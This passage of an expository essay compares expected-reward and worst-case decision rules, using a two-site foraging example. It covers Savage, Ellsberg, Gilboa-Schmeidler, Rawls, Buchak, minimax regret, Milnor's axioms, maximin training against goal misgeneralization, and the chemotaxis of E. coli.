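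Savage used the same principle to support another axiom, P3, which Baccelli and Hartmann prove is equivalent to a dominance condition. The first half of this condition requires an agent to like an act at least as much as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Maximin satisfies this. The second half requires a strict preference if the outcome is also better in some state that the agent does not rule out, which maximin can violate. For example, with the sensor off, doubling the food on the left leaves the guarantee of going left at 0. A tie-breaking rule can fix this, but it cannot make maximin satisfy P2.

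Savage's theory has difficulties of its own. P2 is plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat the length of their life as a state, because quitting affects it. In a POMDP the agent's actions also change the hidden state, so Savage's states have to be whole environments, each including a starting state and how the world responds to every action. The theory also requires preferences among a huge range of acts, some of them absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an act that brings everyone total bliss in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

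The six axioms do not determine which prior an agent should have. An agent that gives the left a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.01 can both satisfy them all, although the second will usually miss the food if it lands on the left four times in five.

### The complete class theorem

Wald himself supplied an argument that does not start from preferences. His complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior. So an agent that rejects priors but avoids dominated policies will still follow a policy that some Bayesian would choose.

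With two environments, we can see why by drawing each policy as a point, with its reward when the food is on the left along one axis and its reward when the food is on the right along the other. Because the agent can randomise, the points fill a convex region. With the sensor on, the outer edge of the region runs from (1, 0), always going left, through (0.75, 0.75), following the sensor, to (0, 1), always going right. Every undominated policy lies on this edge. At any point on it we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the line has the form

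$$q\,x + (1-q)\,y = c,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two rewards and $q$ is between 0 and 1. No policy lies beyond the line, so no policy averages more than $c$ when the prior probability of left is $q$.

Going left after "left" and otherwise staying put earns 0.85 on the left and 0.3 on the right. An agent that, with probability 0.4, ignores the sensor and goes left, and otherwise follows the sensor, earns 0.85 and 0.45. This mixture dominates the first policy, which therefore lies inside the region. The mixture is optimal when $q$ is 0.75.

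The picture works for any finite number of environments. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that the connection between undominated and Bayesian policies weakens when there are infinitely many environments, as when an unknown quantity can be any real number. Every undominated policy is still Bayesian if the problem is compact and continuous, which roughly means that sequences of policies or environments have limits within the problem and that small changes have small effects. Under weaker conditions, an undominated policy may be only a limit of Bayesian ones. Such limits can be dominated, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several averages at once. In *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) removed the need for these conditions by allowing priors that give some environments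 an infinitely small but positive probability.

A Bayesian policy can be dominated as well. An agent that is certain the food is on the left ignores the reward its policy would get if the food were on the right, so it may pick a policy that does needlessly badly in that case. If there are finitely many environments, a prior that gives each one nonzero probability prevents this.

The theorem is a weak argument against maximin. It does not favour one prior over another, so the least favourable prior is as acceptable as any other. The theorem also applies to one decision problem at a time, so an agent could use a different prior in each problem, as a maximin agent in effect does, without choosing a dominated policy. Only something like Savage's axioms, which link choices across problems, requires the agent to use the same prior throughout.

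### The long run

A more practical argument is that an agent that maximises expected reward will almost certainly do better over many decisions. With the sensor off and food on the left with probability 0.8 on each trip, going left once has a 0.2 probability of earning less than staying put. Over ten independent trips, staying put earns 4, and the chance that always going left earns less than that is below one in a thousand. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the average reward per trip from going left is within any given distance of 0.8 approaches 1 as the number of trips grows.

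The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people make many important decisions, such as whom to marry, only a few times. The argument also requires the trips to be independent. If the food lands once and stays there, and the agent gets no feedback until the end, going left ten times earns either 10 or 0, and the chance of 0 is still 0.2. Repetition averages out luck within an environment, but not uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

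The average also does not approach the figure the agent expects if its probabilities are wrong. If the true chance of left is 0.2, an agent that keeps going left will earn close to 0.2 per trip, and this becomes more certain as it makes more trips. The law of large numbers therefore supports maximising expected reward under the true frequencies, and a maximin agent that knew those frequencies would do the same.

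The sequence must also not end early. Suppose a trip to the wrong site is fatal. Going left every time then earns only 4 on average before the agent dies, however many trips it had hoped to make, and staying put earns more than that in eleven days. An agent that maximised the expected reward of each trip separately would go left and soon die. One that maximised its expected total would stay put until four trips remained and only then start going left, because by that stage it would have little left to lose. The expected-reward objective can handle ruin, then, as long as the agent applies it to the whole sequence. (Growth that multiplies from one generation to the next raises a different problem.)

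### Harsanyi's aeroplane

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues against maximin by imagining someone in New York with two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it requires a flight that might crash. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death, while the worst result of choosing New York is a poor job, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York however unlikely a crash is. Maximin would also forbid them ever to cross a street or drive over a bridge. If death has utility 0, the New York job 0.99 and the Chicago job 1, maximising expected utility favours Chicago whenever the chance of a crash is below 1%, which seems much more sensible.

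Defenders of maximin can reply that they never meant it for such cases. *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle, 2015) notes that the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was criticising, wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Wald's version also doesn't give the answer Harsanyi describes. Airlines have long records of accidents, so a crash is a chance event with a known small probability, and Wald's rule averages over it. A maximin agent who knew only that the chance was below one in 100,000 would assume one in 100,000 and still take the job. Harsanyi's example works against an agent that looks at the worst single outcome, or one that treats "this plane will crash" as a separate environment.

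Harsanyi's objection still has some force, because it also applies to the choice of uncertainty set. He argues that it is irrational for behaviour to depend wholly on very unlikely events regardless of their probability. Suppose the two-site agent's uncertainty set gains one more environment, in which a predator waits at both sites and every trip earns 0. Following the sensor then guarantees 0 instead of 0.75, so the agent stays put for 0.4. An expected-reward agent that gave this environment a probability of one in a million would not change its behaviour.

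Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses must pick a bet or turn down free money, and their pick shows which result they treat as at least as likely. On this view, a maximin agent behaves as if the worst case had a probability of one, or nearly one, but this isn't true of Wald's rule. With the sensor off, an agent that was nearly certain of one site would choose that site, whereas the maximin agent tosses a fair coin. The coin toss is optimal only under the least favourable prior of one half, which, as we have seen, is not a belief.

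### Reward and utility

Whether averaging is reckless depends on what the agent averages, though the thought that it is reckless gives maximin some of its appeal. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. A utility function with this property is concave, meaning its graph flattens as the amount rises.

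Suppose utility is the square root of wealth. Someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of 94.9 without the ticket and an expected utility of 70.7 with it, so they should not buy it. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 without it and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 with it, so they should buy it. Both maximise expected utility with the same function, and neither considers the worst case separately.

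The two-site agent can be cautious in the same way. If its rewards are amounts of food and its utility is the fifth root of the amount, the 0.4 from staying has a utility of 0.83. With the sensor off and a prior of 0.8, going left has an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent stays, as the maximin agent did in the first version of the example. But if the prior rises to 0.9, this agent goes left, while a maximin agent still stays. We therefore have to vary the probabilities to tell whether an agent is cautious about amounts or follows maximin.

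A maximin agent's choices also depend on the utility function. When the rewards were 0, 0.4 and 1, the best guarantee without the sensor came from a coin toss worth 0.5. With the fifth-root function, the toss is still worth 0.5, but staying put guarantees 0.83, so the maximin agent stays.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

None of these arguments gives the agent a prior, and that is the main weakness of the expected-reward objective. Itzhak Gilboa and co-authors imagine that you are about to hear a talk and are asked whether all cydophines are abordites, the subject of the talk. You don't know whether the words refer to enzymes, algebraic groups or the grammar of an ancient language. They argue that choosing a single probability would be "akin to pretending that we know something that we don't". A uniform prior doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities it assigns depend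 on how we divide up the possibilities.

The usual Bayesian reply is to put a prior over the models too. Suppose the two-site agent thinks its sensor is equally likely to have a reliability of 0.6 or 0.9. For a single trip, it should act as if the reliability were the average, 0.75, so with a prior of 0.8 that the food is on the left, it ignores the sensor. If it makes many trips and sees where the food was each time, it can learn how reliable the sensor is. After two correct readings, the probability that the reliability is 0.9 rises to 0.69 and the average reliability to 0.81, just above the 0.8 needed for the agent to start following the sensor.

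This works only if the prior includes a model close to the truth, because Bayes's rule cannot raise the probability of a model that started at zero. If the sensor is wrong nine times out of ten, perhaps because someone has wired it backwards, the agent will become almost certain that its reliability is 0.6. It will keep choosing the left for an average of 0.8, although it could earn 0.9 by doing the opposite of what the sensor indicates.

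Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the agent repeats its calculation with different priors to see whether the answer changes. Following the sensor is optimal for every prior between 0.25 and 0.75, so an agent unsure whether its prior should be 0.5 or 0.7 does not need to decide. The choice between 0.7 and 0.9 does matter, because always going left earns 0.05 less than following the sensor at 0.7 and 0.15 more at 0.9. An agent that gives 0.7 and 0.9 equal weight is in effect using a single prior of 0.8, so it goes left. An agent that compares the lowest average reward of each policy, 0.7 for going left and 0.75 for following the sensor, is using maximin over the range of priors and follows the sensor.

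## Arguments for guarding against the worst case

An agent that ranks policies by their lowest average reward across a range of priors needs a reason to care about the lowest one. It might face an opponent, have no probabilities it can trust, be unable to bear a loss beyond a certain size, or be able to get a guarantee while giving up little expected reward. Each reason depends on certain conditions, and where they hold, maximising expected reward often leads to the same choice.

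### Opponents and companions

Suppose a rival chooses where to put the food in the two-site example and keeps whatever the agent doesn't find. If the agent usually goes left when its sensor is off, the rival will soon start putting the food on the right most of the time. Tossing a fair coin guarantees the agent an expected reward of 0.5 wherever the food is. Planning for the worst case makes sense here because the rival is trying to bring it about. Maximising expected reward against a skilful rival would also earn 0.5, since such a rival would put the food on each side equally often.

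A maximin agent earns less than it could against a careless rival. If the rival puts the food on the left 70% of the time out of habit, always going left earns 0.7 on average, while maximin's coin flip still earns 0.5. But the agent needs some confidence that the habit will last, because a rival could fake one as a trap.

Maximin is also a poor rule when the other party wants the agent to succeed. Suppose a parent hides food on the left or right for its young to find. A youngster that always goes left will find the food every time once the parent learns to put it there, but one that tosses a coin, as maximin recommends, will find it only half the time.

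Agents' interests often agree only in part. Suppose two hunters, an agent and its companion, can catch prey only if they go to the same site. The agent gets 1 if they meet on the left and 2 if they meet on the right, its companion gets 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and neither gets anything if they miss each other. The agent's maximin policy is to go left with probability 2/3, which earns it an average of 2/3 whatever the companion does. This protects the agent against a companion who would go hungry just to hurt it, but earns it less than meeting at either site, which would give each hunter at least 1.

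An opponent can also harm you without controlling the outcome, by knowing more than you do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an early draft of their critique of ambiguity aversion, give the examples of betting on a horse and buying a used car. Suppose a stranger who has counted the balls in an urn offers an even bet that pays you if the next ball is red. The stranger will probably offer this only if most of the balls are some other colour, so you should refuse even if you first thought red was 50% likely. Maximin recommends refusing, and so does expected reward if you treat the offer as evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that caution about unknown odds makes sense only when somebody better informed may act against your interests, and nobody like that placed the food in the original two-site example.

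### Ellsberg's urn

Many economists think that unknown odds can justify caution even without an opponent. Their main example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor names a colour and wins $100 if one ball drawn from the urn is that colour.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
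|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior can produce both preferences. The first requires $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The second requires

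$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides gives $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow.

An agent that ranks the bets by their lowest chance of winning makes both choices. Ellsberg described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" and held that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in cases like this.

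### From axioms to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, gave this behaviour a foundation like the one Savage had given expected utility. Their options assign a lottery with known odds to each state. They assume that the agent can rank all options consistently, that small changes in the odds do not cause jumps in its ranking, and that it likes an option at least as much as another if the result is at least as good in every state. Expected utility needs all of this too. The difference lies in two further axioms:

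- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a prize that is the same in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

The usual Independence axiom allows mixing with any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. For example, a coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever is in the urn, although either bet alone might have no chance of winning. Mixing with a constant prize cannot provide a hedge because it adds the same amount in every state, so their weaker axiom allows mixing only with constant prizes.

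Their theorem states that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it has a utility function $u$ and a set $C$ of priors such that it ranks every option $f$ by

$$\min_{P \in C} \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its preferences determine a single closed and convex set $C$.

The proof begins with options that give the same lottery in every state. For these, certainty-independence is the ordinary Independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utility function. Every other option is exactly as good as one of these constant options, so we can value it at that constant option's utility. We write this value as $I(a)$, where $a$ lists the option's utility in each state.

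Certainty-independence implies that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number, and that adding a constant $c$ in every state raises the value by $c$. Uncertainty aversion then implies that

$$I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b).$$

A function with these properties is concave, so for any list $a$, some weighted sum of utilities equals $I$ at $a$ and is never below it elsewhere. The weights cannot be negative, because improving the result in a state never lowers an option's value, and they add up to 1, because a constant option is worth its own utility. Each set of weights is therefore a prior, and $I$ is the lowest of these weighted sums.

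We can picture the result with two states. Suppose an agent's set of priors puts the chance of food on the left anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. It values a reward of $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right at $0.2x + 0.8y$ if $x$ is larger, and at $0.9x + 0.1y$ if $y$ is larger. On a plot of $x$ against $y$, the pairs of rewards it values equally form a line that bends where $x = y$, and this bend makes hedging worthwhile. For an agent with one prior, the line would be straight.

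Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms imply Wald's rule if $C$ is the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible. But the axioms do not require $C$ to match the evidence. Someone who considered only urns with 29 to 31 black balls would make both of Ellsberg's choices, although the urn could hold any number from 0 to 60. The theorem therefore shows that a cautious agent can be consistent, but it does not determine how cautious the agent should be.

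People may not be very cautious. Someone who judged each bet by its lowest chance of winning across every possible urn would bet on red rather than black even if the urn held only one red ball, because it might hold no black balls. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people were indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

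### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject ambiguity aversion partly because it makes people sensitive to sunk costs, which they illustrate with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose every winning bet on the urn pays 10. Before the draw, the agent can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. Without the fee, it gets nothing if the ball is yellow. After the draw, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent must bet on red or black.

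Suppose an agent considers every possible urn and keeps to its plan. If the fee is 3, it pays and plans to bet on black, because "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. This guarantees it 20/3 − 3, or about 3.67. If the fee is 4, paying would guarantee only 2.67, so the agent doesn't pay and bets on red for a guarantee of 3.33. In both cases it knows the same thing and can win the same amount when it bets, yet it bets on different colours. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that anyone who behaves like this should be embarrassed, since ignoring sunk costs is one of the first lessons of economics.

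The agent would still bet on black if somebody else had paid its fee. It bets on black because it would have won with a yellow ball, and betting on both colours removes the uncertainty about how many there are of each. The disagreement is about whether a hedge against yellow should still count once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow. An agent that thinks it shouldn't will recalculate, and then it faces the changes of plan described earlier and may want to avoid free information.

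Siniscalchi replies that such an agent still values information, and avoids it only to keep to its plan. Both sides judge rationality by whether the agent would stand by its choices once they were explained to it. Siniscalchi argues that an agent that still wants to choose this way after reflection passes this test, and that the critics are only reporting their own preferences. However, Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational for an agent to fail to foresee its own change of mind and so end up with less in every state than it could have had.

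Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do, so refusing bets with unknown odds is a good habit, and people may carry it over to experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007) in which 80% of participants were averse to ambiguity. Among those who correctly combined the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, and among those who did not, 95% were averse to it. This is good evidence that confusion affects choices in laboratory bets, but weaker evidence about decisions in which no calculation would supply the missing odds.

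Another reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, similarly argues that Ellsberg's urns are a poor setting for understanding why reasonable people might be sensitive to ambiguity. It adds that many of the critics' arguments do not apply to more recent models.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, recommend that an agent admit to having no prior when it lacks information, but this does not commit the agent to maximin. An agent with a set of priors could rank one option above another only when it has higher expected utility under every prior, or it could give some weight to the most favourable prior as well as the least favourable. To judge options by their lowest expected utility, the agent must also be averse to uncertainty, and Siniscalchi describes attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, like attitudes to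 risk.

### Losses below a threshold

Rawls, who thought that maximin was unsuitable as a general rule, named three conditions under which it makes sense:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities, or has good reason to discount them.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Suppose the two-site agent needs 0.3 of a unit of food to survive the night and has no use for more. With the sensor off, it survives wherever the food is if it stays put, but if it goes left, it survives only if the food is on the left. Staying is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent would stay under almost any sensible rule, not only maximin.

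Now suppose extra food has some value, with survival worth 1 and a full meal another 0.1. If $q$ is the probability of food on the left, going left is worth $1.1q$ on average and staying is worth 1. An expected-reward agent will go left only if $q$ is above 0.91, or right only if $q$ is below 0.09, so it can decide to stay without an exact prior as long as it is not nearly certain where the food is. If the extra food were worth 0.5, the agent would stay only for priors between 1/3 and 2/3, and it would need to know more about the probabilities. So the more fully Rawls's last two conditions hold, the less the agent needs reliable probabilities, and the more often maximin and expected reward agree.

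A threshold can also count against maximising the lowest amount of food. If the agent needs 0.5 to survive, it will certainly die if it stays put for 0.4, so it should gamble on one of the sites. The threshold supports playing safe only if some option guarantees enough food to survive.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The strong form of the precautionary principle requires us to act against a serious harm even if we are not sure it will happen. Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes should count, because precautions might cause disasters too. Without this restriction, someone could imagine that cutting carbon emissions would lead to economic collapse and then war, and the principle would seem to forbid cutting them.

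This requirement is in tension with Rawls's first condition, because judging whether a threat is realistic requires at least a rough idea of its probability. The two are compatible if policymakers can tell that a threat is credible without being able to say whether its probability is 2% or 20%. They still have to set a threshold for credibility, and under a maximin rule the whole decision can depend on that threshold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection to Gardiner, describing several precautionary practices in navigation and arguing that together they fit our intuitions better than his single principle does.

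Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers an alternative that gives more weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others. Arrange an option's possible utilities from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_n$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of getting at least $u_i$. The option's value is then

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}),$$

where the function $r$ describes the agent's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, each possible improvement on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability.

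Buchak illustrates this with a choice of career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of one worth 10, with failure worth 0 in both cases. Music has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99, but a cautious agent with $r(p) = p^2$ values music at only 0.1 and law at 0.98. In the two-site example with the sensor off, staying put is worth 0.4. The same agent values going left at 0.64 if its prior is 0.8, so it goes left, but at 0.36 if its prior is 0.6, so it stays put. Unlike a maximin agent, it responds to its prior and will accept a small risk for a large enough gain.

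Buchak argues that when we do not know how much risk other people would accept, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. On this view, because future generations will bear the damage of drastic climate change, policymakers should accept large sacrifices to avoid even a fairly small chance of it. The argument still counts those sacrifices, which answers the complaint that strong precaution ignores the harm that precautions do. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise separates caution about bad outcomes from caution about unknown probabilities. It argues that caution about bad outcomes better supports both the precautionary principle and Rawls's view that inequalities in society must benefit the worst-off.

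### A guarantee that costs little

A guarantee can be worth having just because the agent gives up little average reward to get it. When the prior is 0.8, following the sensor lowers the two-site agent's average reward by 0.05 and raises its guaranteed reward by 0.75, or 15 times as much. When the prior is 0.99, the guarantee rises by only about 3 times as much as the average falls. With the sensor off and a prior of 0.8, tossing a coin raises the guarantee by less than twice as much as it lowers the average.

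The agent could also accept a weaker guarantee. For example, it could require an average reward of at least 0.5 in each state and otherwise maximise its expected reward. With the sensor on and a prior of 0.8, it would then go left regardless of the sensor a third of the time and follow the sensor the rest of the time. Its expected reward would be 0.767, between the 0.75 from always following the sensor and the 0.8 from always going left.

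The weakness of this argument is that the agent needs a prior to know that the guarantee lowers its expected reward only slightly. The loss of 0.05 is an average under the prior of 0.8, and whether the guarantee justifies that loss depends on how much the agent distrusts the prior. (With ε-contamination, a distrust of one part in 16 was enough.) The argument is therefore a good one for an agent that has a prior but doubts it. An agent with no prior has to measure the loss another way, such as by comparing its reward in each state with the best it could have earned there.

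### Minimax regret

That comparison is the basis of minimax regret, the rule that came from Savage's reading of Wald. The regret of a policy in an environment is how far it falls short of the best policy for that environment. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',e) - V(\pi,e)\Big].$$

Suppose option A pays 100 in one state and nothing in the other, while option B pays 1 in both.

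| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Guarantee | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Maximin selects B, which gives up a possible 99 units of reward to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret selects A. Few people would choose B unless they were almost certain of state 2 or desperately needed that 1 unit.

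In the two-site example, the best possible reward is 1 wherever the food is, so regret is always 1 minus the reward, and maximin agrees with minimising the largest regret. The two rules disagree if we add an environment in which a predator waits at both sites and every trip earns 0. Maximin then switches from following the sensor to staying put. Regret counts a disaster only to the extent that a different choice would have helped, so following the sensor has a regret of 0.4 with the predator and 0.25 without it. The largest regret from staying put is 0.6, which occurs when there is no predator, so an agent that minimises its largest regret and does not randomise keeps following the sensor.

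Under the regret rule, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. If the table also had an option C, which loses 50 in state 1 and pays 120 in state 2, the best possible result in state 2 would be 120. The largest regret would then be 120 for A, 119 for B and 150 for C, so the agent would switch from A to B, although both pay exactly what they did before. Maximin doesn't have this fault, because the guarantee of one option does not depend on what else is available. The fault matters less for an agent whose options never change, but the designer of such an agent could alter its behaviour by giving it an extra action that it never uses.

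### Training agents to minimise regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained for average reward with agents trained to minimise regret. In one test, a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that learns only to go to that corner will do well in training. The researchers then tested the mouse in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere.

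If the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. Training for average reward can easily stop that close to the best possible score, so it may never correct the mistake. But the regret in one of the unusual mazes can be nearly 1, no matter how rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mixture of the mazes.

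To train for average reward, the researchers drew mazes at random from a fixed distribution. To train for low regret, they used a second program that stored mazes where the mouse's estimated regret was high and had the mouse practise on them. Some versions of the program also edited these mazes to make similar ones. The researchers estimated regret either from the mouse's best score in each maze or by calculating the highest possible score exactly.

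Mice trained for average reward went to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret methods succeeded when only 1% did. In a second task, where the misleading target was a dish that usually held the cheese, average-reward training also succeeded with 1%. The most advanced regret method, which edited mazes and calculated regret exactly, succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

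The third task shows how much the editing method depends on good estimates of regret. The mouse had to collect keys and open chests, and the danger was that it would learn to collect more keys than it needed. When the method had to estimate regret from the mouse's own best scores, it did worse than training for average reward. The mouse seldom got a high score by chance in the unusual mazes, so its best score there was usually below the best possible score, and the method underestimated its regret.

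Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that a maximin objective can fail when even the best policy earns little. For instance, if a maze has no path to the cheese, every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have the same worst-case reward. Their regret in that maze is also 0, so the maze doesn't affect which policy the regret rule selects.

The mouse could see the whole maze, so zero regret was possible in theory. An agent that sees only part of its environment usually has some regret whatever it does. In the two-site example, even following the sensor leaves a regret of 0.25. The proof extends to such agents, with a slightly weaker result that allows for this unavoidable regret.

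### What each rule gives up

The mathematician John Milnor showed that every rule for choosing without probabilities has some fault of this kind. He did so by studying the rules' axioms in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 memorandum published in 1954.

Two of the rules are new here. The first, usually named after Laplace, treats all states as equally likely. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the second in 1951. It takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst results, with the same weights for every option. Like maximin and minimax regret, both rules rank all the available options, ignore how we label the options and states, and prefer an option that is strictly better in every state. They differ on four further conditions:

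- New options: adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
- Bonuses: adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state does not change the ranking.
- Copied states: listing a state twice does not change the ranking.
- Hedging: if two options are equally good, an even mixture of them is at least as good.

| Rule | New options | Bonuses | Copied states | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
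| Equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Options A and B show how maximin fails with bonuses. If both pay an extra 5 in state 2, A pays 100 or 5 and B pays 1 or 6. Maximin now ranks A above B, although the bonus is the same whichever option the agent picks. The equal-probabilities rule fails when we divide "food on the right" into "food on the right, cloudy" and "food on the right, clear", because the probability of food on the left falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Hurwicz's rule fails on hedging with Ellsberg's urn. If the three colours are the states, bets on black and on yellow each pay $100 at best and $0 at worst. A coin toss between them has a best expected result of only $50, so the rule ranks it below both bets.

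No rule can meet all these conditions. Milnor proved that only the equal-probabilities rule meets the basic requirements and the conditions on new options and bonuses, and that rule fails the condition on copied states. A critic of maximin could reject the condition on copied states, which makes sense only if the agent is so ignorant that it has no reason to prefer one way of dividing up the states to another. An agent that knows even roughly how likely the states are will also reject the requirement to ignore their labels. Milnor's axioms therefore support maximin only for an agent in complete ignorance, and even then only if it would rather give up the condition on bonuses than any of the others.

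Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, an agent can ignore those bad states and still satisfy the axioms. For example, it could ignore a storm so destructive that the agent's best result in it would be worse than its worst result in any other weather.

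## The maximin account of bacterial chemotaxis

Evolution might produce organisms that behave as maximin requires even if a reasoning agent has no good grounds for the rule. In 2010 the physicists Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola argued that it had done so in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, which is movement guided by chemical concentrations. In *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, Celani and Vergassola claimed that the bacterium's measured response to food maximizes its minimum uptake across the different ways the food could be spread out. Marzen's description of bacteria as approximate maximiners builds on this result.

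Chemotaxis fits the POMDP framework. The hidden state is the cell's position, its direction and the concentration of food everywhere around it. The cell observes only the molecules that bind to its surface. It chooses when to turn, and its reward is the food it meets. Its policy is a fixed chemical response to what it has sensed in the last few seconds.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by turning long filaments called flagella, each with its own motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. Runs last one or two seconds at about 20 micrometres per second, and tumbles last a fraction of a second (Vergassola, 2011, *Bacterial chemotaxis*). The new direction is mostly random, so over more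 than a few seconds the cell's path is a random walk.

The cell can change how long it runs, but it cannot choose its new direction. It compares the current concentration of food with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if the concentration has risen, it becomes less likely to tumble. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the food.

The comparison depends on a fast chemical process and a slow one. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, which activates a messenger protein, CheY. Active CheY makes the motors more likely to switch to clockwise rotation. When an attractant (a chemical that the cell swims towards) binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a tenth of a second, and the cell tumbles less. Two other enzymes add and remove methyl groups on the receptors, which gradually cancels the attractant's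 effect. *Limits of feedback control in bacterial chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) reports that this takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Because the number of methyl groups lags behind changes in the concentration, it acts as a memory of earlier concentrations.

### The response function and precise adaptation

Biologists can measure this memory by giving a cell a brief pulse of attractant and recording how its chance of running changes afterwards. The result is the response function $K(t)$, the change in the probability of running $t$ seconds after a pulse of unit size. If the responses are small, they simply add up, so $K$ also determines how the cell reacts to any other history of concentrations. *Haloarchaea swim slowly for optimal chemotactic efficiency in low nutrient environments*, which simulates a different group of swimming microbes, uses a rule of this form for the tumbling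 rate:

$$r(t) = r_0\Big[1 - \int_0^\infty K(s)\,c(t-s)\,ds\Big]$$

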